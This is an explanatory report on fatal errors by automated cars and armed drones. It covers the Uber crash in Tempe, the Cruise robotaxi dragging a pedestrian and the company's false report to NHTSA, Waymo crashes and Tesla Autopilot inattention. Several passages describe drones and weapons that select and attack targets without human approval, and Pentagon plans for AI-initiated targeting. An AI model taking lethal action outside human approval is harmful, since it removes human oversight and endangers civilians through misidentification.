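# Fatal Errors of Self-Driving Cars and Armed Drones: Accident Patterns, Reliability and Incident Reporting

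## Which machines are meant, and who was in control of them?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. An armed drone is an aircraft that carries a weapon and has nobody on board. A crew usually flies it remotely over a radio or satellite link. Self-driving cars have hit and killed people, as an Uber test car did in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Drone crews have fired on people they mistook for someone else. In one such case, a US strike in Kabul in 2021 killed ten civilians.

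The everyday names for these machines don't show who was in control. People use "self-driving" both for cars whose drivers must constantly watch the road and for taxis with no one in the driver's seat. "Drone" covers both aircraft whose crews choose every target and weapons that find their own. A death involving one of these machines may therefore be strong evidence about its software or almost none, depending on who was in control.

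### From sensor to action

The software of an automated car runs a loop many times a second. Cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings. The software detects objects and classifies each one as a car, a cyclist, a pedestrian or something harmless, such as a plastic bag. It tracks each object by matching it from one moment to the next, which gives its speed and direction. It then uses the object's class and motion to predict where it will be over the next few seconds. A planning program chooses a path and a speed that stay clear of the predicted positions, and the car brakes, accelerates or steers accordingly. Some newer designs do the same job with one neural network trained to go from camera images to driving commands, so engineers can no longer inspect each stage separately.

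An error early in this chain affects the later stages. If the software classifies a child on a scooter as an adult on foot, it will predict too low a speed. The planner, even when working correctly, may then choose a path through the spot where the child is about to be.

Armed forces also have a chain, and people do most of the work in it. *JP 3-60* (2018), a US Department of Defense manual on choosing and attacking targets, divides a strike at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Staff first find a possible target by detecting it. They then fix it by pointing sensors at it, confirming what it is ("positive identification") and locating it precisely enough to hit. Observers then track it. If they lose it, they will probably have to fix it again, because a van that reappears from behind a building may be a different van.

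"Target" is also the name of the step at which somebody decides whether to attack. Staff check the proposed target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. They also estimate the harm to bystanders, choose a suitable weapon and obtain approval. The crew carrying out the attack must keep checking the target's identity in case the scene changes. Afterwards, analysts assess whether the weapon hit and what damage it did. When one aircraft carries both the camera and the missile, it may complete the whole sequence with much less coordination and a shorter approval process, according to the Department of Defense.

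The two chains match fairly well at the start. Sensing and classifying correspond to finding and fixing, and both chains depend on continuous tracking. But the car's software mostly has to predict where something will be in three seconds, and rarely needs to know who it is, while a strike depends almost entirely on the target's identity. The car's loop also has no separate approval step, because engineers set the rules before the trip began.

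Control of self-driving cars and armed drones differs most in what happens when the situation is unclear. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, so it keeps moving while its software processes an unclear shape in the road, and doing nothing may be fatal. A drone crew in doubt can nearly always hold fire, although under the targeting manual commanders also weigh the danger of letting a target go. A fatal error by a car is therefore often a failure to brake, whereas in a strike it is a shot that someone should not have taken.

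### Cars: whose job is it to watch the road?

The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering body that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). In SAE's chart for the public (SAE, 2021), a Level 1 feature either keeps the car in its lane or controls its speed. A Level 2 feature does both at once, but the person in the driver's seat is still driving, even with their feet off the pedals and without steering. Engineers call this "partial driving automation", though the plainer name is driver assistance. According to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a lay explanation of the standard, anyone who has to pay attention is still driving.

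From Level 3 upwards, the software is an automated driving system, which does all the driving while it is on. At Level 3, with a traffic-jam feature for instance, a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system never needs a person to take over, so a local driverless taxi may have no steering wheel or pedals. Level 3 and 4 systems work only within set operating conditions, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times of day their makers designed them for. Engineers call these conditions the "operational design domain". A Level 5 car would have no such limits.

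Two rules in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) are important for reading crash reports. The level applies to the feature that is switched on, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in the car park. The design of the system determines each party's role, whatever anyone actually does, so a driver who ignores the road while cruise control is running still has the role of driver. The second rule is sensible for assigning duties, but it means that "who was in control?" can ask either whose job it was or who was actually doing it, and in several fatal crashes the two answers differed.

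Automatic emergency braking does not count toward a car's automation level, because it acts only briefly and does not drive the car. A car at any level may have it.

Companies testing automated driving systems on public roads have often put an employee, the safety driver, behind the wheel to take over when the system errs, because nobody yet knows whether the software can manage alone. The software in these test cars is meant to drive without supervision eventually, whereas a driver-assistance system is designed to rely on a driver's supervision. The two kinds of car look the same to a bystander, since both have a person in the driver's seat while software steers.

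In driverless operation the driver's seat is empty or missing, but people may still be involved remotely. Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* reports that the 2021 revision of the standard has separate terms for remote assistance and remote driving. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice when the software cannot work out how to proceed, and the software goes on driving. A remote driver drives the car. Only a remote driver could be expected to brake for a pedestrian, and then only if the video arrived quickly enough.

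Even some manufacturers and operators mix up the categories when they report crashes to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page, NHTSA warns that some of them filed driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, or vice versa.

### Drones: who chose the target?

In most of the mistaken drone strikes on record, people made the decision to strike, using remotely piloted drones. A crew flies the aircraft, watches its video and fires the missile. Analysts and commanders elsewhere may watch the same video and approve the strike.

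When jamming cuts the radio signal in the last stretch of an attack, the operator usually loses the drone, so engineers gave some drones enough image recognition to finish the flight on their own. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, explains in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) that the drone stores an image of the target and stays locked on even if the target moves. A person still picks the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators chose the target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their course and continue after losing the signal.

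*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive governing such weapons, defines an autonomous weapon roughly as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some autonomous weapons let an operator watch and override them, which is often called having a "human on the loop". With a "human in the loop", the weapon attacks only after a person consents. The idea predates the current wave of AI. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, seeks out and destroys radar transmitters, and Just Security regards it as arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, as able to find, choose and attack targets without an operator. Some analysts think the Turkish Kargu-2 attacked retreating forces in Libya by itself, but its manufacturer denies that it worked that way.

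A person chooses the target of a homing drone, while an autonomous weapon selects its own, but this distinction is less firm than it looks. The Department of Defense classes homing drones as "semi-autonomous". Their software may detect and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected ones and time the shot, provided an operator selects what to attack. An operator can therefore decide on a strike without having identified anybody himself, since he may have accepted a label that came from software.

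The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but not a general type of tank. Just Security gives the example of a swarm of drones sent against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for tanks one at a time, the directive doesn't make clear whether a person selected those targets. Whether some homing missiles count as semi-autonomous also depends on how troops fire them. The crew has to launch so that, with luck and good procedure, the intended target is the only one in the seeker's view when it switches on.

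A weapon's class can also depend on how a force uses it. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission with an operator "on the loop", meaning that the operator supervises it. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews, found in early 2025 that Ukrainian forces were automating target recognition and the last stretch of flight, but that humans still decided whether to attack. In 2024, Ukraine built nearly two million drones of all kinds and started to buy 10,000 AI-enhanced ones. Stepanenko writes that by May 2025 Russia was fielding small groups of drones that reportedly selected targets without an operator approving the strike.

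US doctrine is also shifting. The Pentagon revised its targeting manual in April 2026 but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries an account by Bloomberg reporters who read the revision. They report that a human initiates actions in current practice, while the new chapter on the future describes AI initiating them under human monitoring. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

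| Machine | Who senses | Who decides | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance (Level 2) | Software, and a driver who must watch the road | Software steers and sets speed; the driver is responsible | The driver |
| Automated driving with a safety driver | Software, with the safety driver as a check | Software | The safety driver, if he notices in time |
| Driverless car | Software | Software | Software; on some services, remote staff or a passenger |
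| Remotely piloted drone | Crew and analysts, through its sensors | Crew and commanders | Crew and commanders, until late in the attack |
| Drone that homes on a chosen target | A person picks the target out, often with software's help; software follows it | A person | The operator, while the link holds |
| Autonomous weapon | Software | Software, within limits people set beforehand | An operator, if the design allows it and the link holds |

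### What counts as a wrong target

Larry Lewis studies civilian casualties at CNA, a US research organisation that works for the armed forces. In 2018 he described two main ways in which attacks kill civilians. In collateral damage, the force attacks what it considers a valid target and also kills civilians nearby. In misidentification, the force attacks a target that it wrongly believes is valid. A wrong-target strike is a misidentification, whether a person or software made the error.

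CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) draws on several thousand incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen, from which CNA derived three types of collateral damage and two of misidentification. Poor perception explains only some of the errors. In one case, a pilot had sound information about a threat but associated it with the wrong location and attacked the civilians and friendly troops there. CNA (2018) describes troops mistaking girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. That share includes casualties caused by snipers and helicopter crews as well as drones.

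Expected harm to bystanders is a separate matter because somebody has, or should have, estimated it before approving the strike. The law of war allows some such harm if it is not excessive in relation to the military gain. Mistaking a civilian for a legitimate target also makes that estimate wrong, because the staff did not count the targeted person as a civilian.

A miss is also different from a misidentification, at least in principle. Combat footage from January 2024, which Stepanenko cites, shows a Russian Lancet-3 drone locking on to an armoured vehicle, swerving at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. The steering may have failed, which would make this a miss. Or the image software may have lost the vehicle and matched the debris instead, which would make it a machine's misidentification after a person had chosen correctly. The footage doesn't show which happened. A deliberate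 attack on civilians doesn't raise this question, because the attacker knows who they are, and it is a crime that better sensors would not prevent.

Crashes and strikes also differ in intent. Nobody who builds or operates an automated car wants it to hit anyone, so the harm in a crash is unintended. A crew that mistakes a farmer for a fighter and fires on him intends to kill that man, but not to kill a farmer. The Department of Defense defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Read literally, this excludes the farmer, because the crew aimed at him. The definition makes sense only if it refers to who the crew believed he was. It also covers unacceptable levels of collateral damage, so it is broader than misidentification.

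A serious crash is immediately recognizable as a failure, but a mistaken drone strike can look the same as a successful one on the drone's camera until someone finds out who was killed.

### Reliable and still deadly

Reliability means doing what the designers intended, at a known rate, under stated conditions. Safety means not causing unacceptable harm. A driverless taxi that stops at the kerb whenever a sensor flickers is unreliable but, in most streets, fairly safe. The missile in Kabul was reliable but unsafe, since it hit the car the crew had aimed it at and the people it killed were civilians.

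CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drone attacks that reached their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The forces involved expected the drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target, not at an exact point on it. These rates count an attack as successful if the drone reached its target, whether or not the operator had picked the right vehicle.

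A rate measured in one set of conditions also does not carry over to others. A car's record on dry suburban streets is poor evidence of how it will perform in snow. The problem is worse for weapons, because an enemy deliberately changes the conditions with jamming, decoys and camouflage. The Department of Defense therefore requires tests against opponents who adapt. It also requires a weapon to break off or request the operator's input before continuing if it cannot stay within the time and area its commander intended. These limits are roughly equivalent to a car's operating conditions.

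The same directive uses "failure" broadly. It lists human error and confusing controls as causes alongside software faults, so a weapon system can fail while every component works. The aim is to cut unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, not to reach the lowest possible risk, which a force could do by never attacking. Road safety involves the same trade-off between risk and use. In both fields, people have to decide how much harm is acceptable before any failure rate can show that a machine is safe.

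## What went wrong when self-driving cars hit people?

The best-documented death involving an automated driving system is that of Elaine Herzberg, 49. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, she was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and software. The software had been driving for 19 minutes, with a safety driver behind the wheel.

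The fullest account of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board is an independent federal agency that determines the probable causes of accidents but does not assign blame. Its investigators had the car's data, so they could work out how the software classified Herzberg and predicted her path from one fraction of a second to the next.

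### Tempe: one pedestrian, many labels

The road was dry and lit by street lamps. Herzberg was crossing from the median, on the car's left, at a place with no crosswalk. The car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. The car was travelling at 44 mph, and firm braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres, so the radar detected her early enough for the car to stop.

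The fault was in how the software predicted movement. It combined an object's tracking history (where it had already been) with a "goal" (where objects of that class usually go). For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. An object labeled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, although the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross if it had tracked her as one for long enough. The software discarded an object's history whenever its label changed.

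| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car and safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | First detection, at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
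| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | No room left to steer around her; one-second delay begins, at 43 mph |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Delay ends; alarm sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Safety driver turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed Herzberg's label, it treated her as a new object with no movement history. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software still predicted her path wrongly because it relied on the goal assigned to that class. It took her for a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, when she was walking across it. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

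Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. The company reported that this version recognized a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is good evidence that the sensors had captured enough data to detect the pedestrian in time to brake, but weaker evidence that the new software was safe in general, because Uber's engineers knew about this crash when they wrote it.

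### One second without brakes

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or applying the brakes more abruptly than the software allowed. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path, and the safety driver could take over. The car didn't alert her when the delay began.

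Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. This is a real danger with unfinished software, since a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind.

The rule for what the car did after the delay is harder to defend. If the maximum permitted braking could still prevent the collision, the car would apply it. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, even though braking hard would reduce the speed of impact, which has a large effect on whether a pedestrian survives.

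The recorded speeds give a rough idea of how much the one-second delay mattered. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Tempe police calculated that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, not counting the time the brakes need to reach full force. Full braking might therefore have stopped the car just short of Herzberg, and would at least have greatly reduced the impact speed. The car slowed by only about 4 mph during the delay, partly because it was already slowing for a planned right turn.

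The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving. Both companies said that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and that the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

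After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, left Volvo's system on and removed the one-second delay. Uber reported no rise in false alarms afterwards, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

### The safety driver and the company behind her

Uber's design relied on the safety driver to handle emergencies. She had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and records from the streaming providers showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the tablet that showed the automated system's state, but the tablet logged no interaction at that time. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and looked up about 1 second before impact. She began to steer 0.02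 seconds before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash. Investigators found a clear line of sight from the driver's seat to Herzberg for the whole 5.6 seconds. In a test four nights later, a police officer driving the same car spotted a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres). He was driving at 5 mph and knew to expect someone, so the test overstates how far away a normal driver would have noticed her, but even a third of that distance would have been enough. Herzberg appears in the dashboard video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found the street considerably brighter than it looks in the recording.

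The board determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed to the crash by not adequately assessing risks, overseeing its safety drivers ineffectively, and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency, the decline in human attention when a machine usually performs well. It attributed all three failures to a poor safety culture. The board also listed as contributing factors that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by methamphetamine, and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

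Uber's test division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to safety. It had once put two employees in each test car but later removed one. A camera filmed the remaining employee, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its safety drivers had encountered people crossing between junctions and their training prepared them for it, but the software had no provision for it.

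Little in Uber's crash record pointed to this weakness. Since September 2016, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of those another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

The safety driver's inattention, which the board named in its "probable cause", may not be the right cause to single out. It was necessary for the crash, but so was a design that left her as the only remaining safeguard and first alerted her a fifth of a second before impact, too late for any driver to respond. The board also concluded that developmental software is bound to have limitations and that the risk depends on the layers of protection around it, which supports a less personal explanation. Uber had removed two of those layers, the factory automatic emergency braking and the second employee in the car.

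### San Francisco: the robotaxi that moved again

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, one of them hit a woman at Fifth and Market Streets and then dragged her along the road. She survived with serious injuries. In January 2024, Cruise (2024) filed a review of its conduct by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with California's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The review included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise commissioned the analysis, and both Cruise and General Motors were clients of the law firm.

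The woman had stepped into the crosswalk against a red light. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the next one, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and fell into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled. Police cited both her and the driver for traffic violations but considered the driver most at fault.

The robotaxi hit the woman 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. Before the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi's software had classified and tracked both correctly, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it did not predict that either would enter the robotaxi's lane, and the robotaxi kept speeding up slightly, from 17.6 to 19.1 mph. Once the woman was tumbling, the software classified her only intermittently. It sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before impact,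 and the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

Exponent attributed this first impact to the Nissan, which had thrown her into the robotaxi's path. Its figures mostly support this. She landed 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, when it was about 6.5 metres away. At that speed it needed about 5 metres to stop, which left roughly a fifth of a second to react. But when the Nissan struck her, the robotaxi still had more than 20 metres in which to stop. A car that slowed down whenever somebody was hit in the next lane could probably have stopped in time. That is a demanding standard, but a careful human driver might have met it.

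The robotaxi's own software, not the Nissan, determined what it did next. Cruise had programmed the car to stop where it was after a severe frontal impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a less serious collision so as not to block traffic. The software worked out where the car had been hit from its tracking data from just before the collision. The woman was lying face down, and only one raised leg, bent towards the neighbouring lane, was in view of the lidar sensors. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

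By then the left front wheel had run over her. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again to pull over. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Several signals could have revealed that the woman was under the car. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The anti-lock brakes activated when the wheel ran over her, and so did the traction control as her body resisted the car's movement. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after first touching her. The software still had not identified a person underneath, and the car stopped because one rear wheel had turned differently from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault.

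Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Uber's system in Tempe had not reported a failed sensor either. Both cars worked as designed, but their designs did not cover the situations they were in.

Cruise's remote staff in Arizona might have noticed more. In an internal interview, one remote operator recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the robotaxi and hearing bumps, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Neither spoke to Quinn Emanuel, so the lawyers could not verify these accounts. Fortune's (2024) own reconstruction also found that the investigation had not established what the remote staff saw. Cruise told California officials that the staff were connected to the car when it moved, but that it moved on its own and they gave input only after it had stopped.

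### What Cruise told the regulators

Early news reports blamed the robotaxi for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. Cruise's executives spent the night trying to correct this. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer wrote in the company's emergency chat channel that the car had moved again after the impact, and confirmed to a colleague that the woman had apparently been under it at the time. By morning, according to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's leadership and more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged her.

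That day Cruise briefed the mayor's office, the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles and others. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed everything and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. In the NHTSA meeting, the employee presenting the video also paused it at the moment of impact and never resumed it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in these briefings. Cruise did send NHTSA the full video that afternoon, and employees said they had discussed the dragging openly with the city's police, fire and transport departments.

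Cruise's omission of the dragging from its written reports is harder to excuse. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes and describe what happened before, during and after them. Cruise left its first report to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging. A deputy general counsel who did know was among those meant to approve the draft, but nobody raised the omission. After misreading a colleague's answer about the woman's medical condition, the paralegal wrote in the ten-day report that there were no updates. Cruise added the dragging only in its third report, a month after the crash, at the urging of General Motors.

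Cruise gave journalists even less information, showing them a clip that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman. The company kept using that clip after it had the full recording.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel read more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 people and concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed Cruise's poor leadership, bad judgement, lack of coordination and "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But the firm did not interview any of the regulators, and it reported second-hand accounts of employees expressing relief that the Department of Motor Vehicles had not noticed the dragging. Dan Luu, who published a condensed version of the review, thinks Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been. He sees the case as a clash between the habits of those companies and those of safety-critical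 industries.

Prosecutors went further than the law firm and, in November 2024, charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company admitted the charge and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The three-year agreement also required Cruise to run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year, and prosecutors could revive the charge if it failed to comply. The admission is hard to reconcile with an innocent mix-up, although an admission made to settle a case is not equivalent to a finding after a trial.

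California's Department of Motor Vehicles had acted much sooner. On 24 October 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits because of how the car had behaved and because Cruise had not disclosed the second movement. The suspension ended Cruise's driverless service in the state, which harmed the company far more than any fine. The state's utilities commission opened proceedings over the same omission. Fortune (2024) reported in January that Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million and had offered $75,000. The commission eventually settled for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

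### Deaths in crashes with driverless Waymos

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The *Los Angeles Times* article "L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes" (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars and reports that the company did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

The first fatal crash involving an automated car with no safety driver happened in San Francisco in January 2025. It involved an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles, and killed one person and a pet. Later in 2025, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo, was thrown into the road and suffered fatal injuries.

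The third death was in Dallas, late in the evening of 7 August 2026. Police told FOX 4 that a man was crossing Maple Avenue outside a crosswalk when a vehicle hit him and pushed him into an oncoming Waymo (*Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*). Both vehicles stopped, and the driver of the first cooperated. Waymo said its car had detected the man and slowed to about 5 mph, and that he struck its left rear (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). If so, the Waymo could have done very little differently.

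The Dallas crash began much like the one in San Francisco in 2023, with a human driver knocking a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path. The important difference is that, according to police, the Waymo in Dallas stopped afterwards.

These judgements about fault rest on police statements, press reports and the company's own description, which are much weaker evidence than the Tempe data. They are enough to tell who hit whom first, but not whether the software could have braked earlier or chosen a safer position on the road.

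Serious crashes since Dallas have followed a similar pattern. On 16 November 2026, a fast-moving car hit a Waymo stopped at a junction in Phoenix and pushed it into a second Waymo. Three people went to hospital, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. One of them, reportedly the driver of the car that hit the Waymo, had life-threatening injuries.

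### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo self-driving car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, during the morning school drop-off, reportedly causing minor injuries. *Waymo Reveals One Of Its Self Driving Vehicles Has Struck A Child*, published by AutoSpies, reproduced a statement from Waymo. The company wrote that the child had suddenly entered the road from behind a tall SUV, and that its software detected the child at once and braked hard, slowing the car from about 17 mph to under 6 mph at contact. Waymo contacted NHTSA the same day.

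On these figures, the braking was very good. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so the Waymo had lost almost nine-tenths of its energy by the time it hit the child. Its software braked as hard as it could even though it could no longer avoid the collision, which Uber's software had not done.

Whether 17 mph was the right speed is still an open question. A driver who passes tall parked vehicles outside a school at drop-off time should expect a child to appear between them. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that started at just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. This calculation is approximate because Waymo's figures are, but it shows that driving a mile or two per hour slower before there is anything to detect can prevent a collision.

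In May 2026, NHTSA was still investigating whether the car had failed to use caution in a school zone, according to FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*. Its investigators can't settle that from how quickly the software reacted, because they need to decide what a careful driver would have done several seconds earlier and compare the car's approach speed with that.

### Caused by the software, or only involving it?

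In many crashes, it is obvious what went wrong. *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, from The Machine Record, describes a crash in Los Angeles on 26 July 2026 in which a car hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow line and ran into a Waymo in the opposite lane. The pedestrian was seriously injured, and would have been even if the Waymo had not been there. NHTSA's records still list the crash as one involving an automated driving system. The Los Angeles Times counted 186 crashes that Waymo reported in Los Angeles County in 2026, and 82 of them happened while the Waymo was stopped.

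A useful test of whether the software caused the harm is whether a competent, attentive driver in its place would have prevented it. In Tempe, such a driver very probably would have, so the software was a cause of Herzberg's death. The safety driver's distraction doesn't change that, because a death can have more than one cause.

Police and insurers assign fault by asking who broke a rule, but a robotaxi can obey every rule and still miss a chance to prevent an injury. A Waymo that isn't at fault in a fatal crash may have done everything possible, or it may have reacted half a second later than a good driver would have. Police reports rarely contain the data needed to show which happened.

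The Cruise crash shows why the test has to be applied to each injury rather than to the crash as a whole. The Nissan caused the first impact, and at most the robotaxi missed an early chance to slow down. But the robotaxi alone caused the dragging by pulling over to the kerb with the pedestrian still under it, which no competent driver who had just run over somebody would have done.

Whether anyone can apply the test depends on who describes the crash. In October 2026 a speeding car hit a stationary Waymo in Atlanta. The detailed account in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* is the one Waymo filed with NHTSA. It may well be accurate, but Cruise's first two reports were the same kind of filing, and anyone who relied on them would have concluded that the Nissan had caused all of the woman's injuries.

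## Why did watching drivers not prevent deaths in partly automated cars?

Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance (Level 2) system, is designed for use with an attentive driver who watches the road. Yet Teslas on Autopilot have driven into crossing trucks in plain view, so the software and the driver failed at the same moment. The two failures are linked, because drivers tend to stop checking software that nearly always works.

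### How long it takes to take over

Better software can make this automation complacency worse, because drivers see fewer errors that would remind them to watch. If a car drifted out of its lane every five minutes, nobody would read a phone behind the wheel, but a driver whose car errs once in several thousand miles can go weeks without needing to intervene and conclude that watching is pointless. The NTSB and academic researchers have repeatedly found that people are bad at "passive vigilance", which means watching for a rare event while having nothing to do. Even the safety driver in Tempe failed to watch the road, although that was the job.

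The driver also gets little help in taking over. A Level 3 car has to signal when it needs a human, but a Level 2 car that fails to detect a truck can't warn the driver about it. The driver has to look up, recognize the hazard, notice that the car isn't braking, judge that it won't, and move a foot to the brake. A driver who has seen the car slow down for many other vehicles has some reason to wait a moment longer before braking.

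At 70 mph (113 km/h), a car travels about 31 metres each second and needs roughly 65 metres to stop under hard braking. A driver who can see a stationary obstacle five seconds ahead therefore has just under three seconds to react and start braking. If the obstacle is visible only two seconds ahead, even a driver who brakes instantly would still hit it, though at a lower speed.

NHTSA measured how drivers used this time in real crashes. According to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators examined crashes from 2018 to 2022 in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit something in its path. For the 109 crashes with enough data, they used onboard video and data logs to estimate when an attentive driver could first have seen the hazard.

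| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | Over 310 metres |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 155 to 310 metres |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 60 to 155 metres |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | Under 60 metres |

The investigators could also work out the driver's response in 135 incidents. In 82 percent of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In 78 percent, the driver steered less than a second before impact or not at all.

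In more than half of the 109 crashes, an attentive driver would have had ample time to act. These numbers can't show how often drivers stop paying attention, because the sample leaves out drivers who looked up in time to avoid a crash. NHTSA didn't compare the drivers who crashed with people driving by hand, who also hit things they should have seen.

### Two trailers in Florida

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned across his path. Neither Brown nor the software braked, and the car hit the trailer at 74 mph. He had held the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he spent on Autopilot, according to EHS Today (2017).

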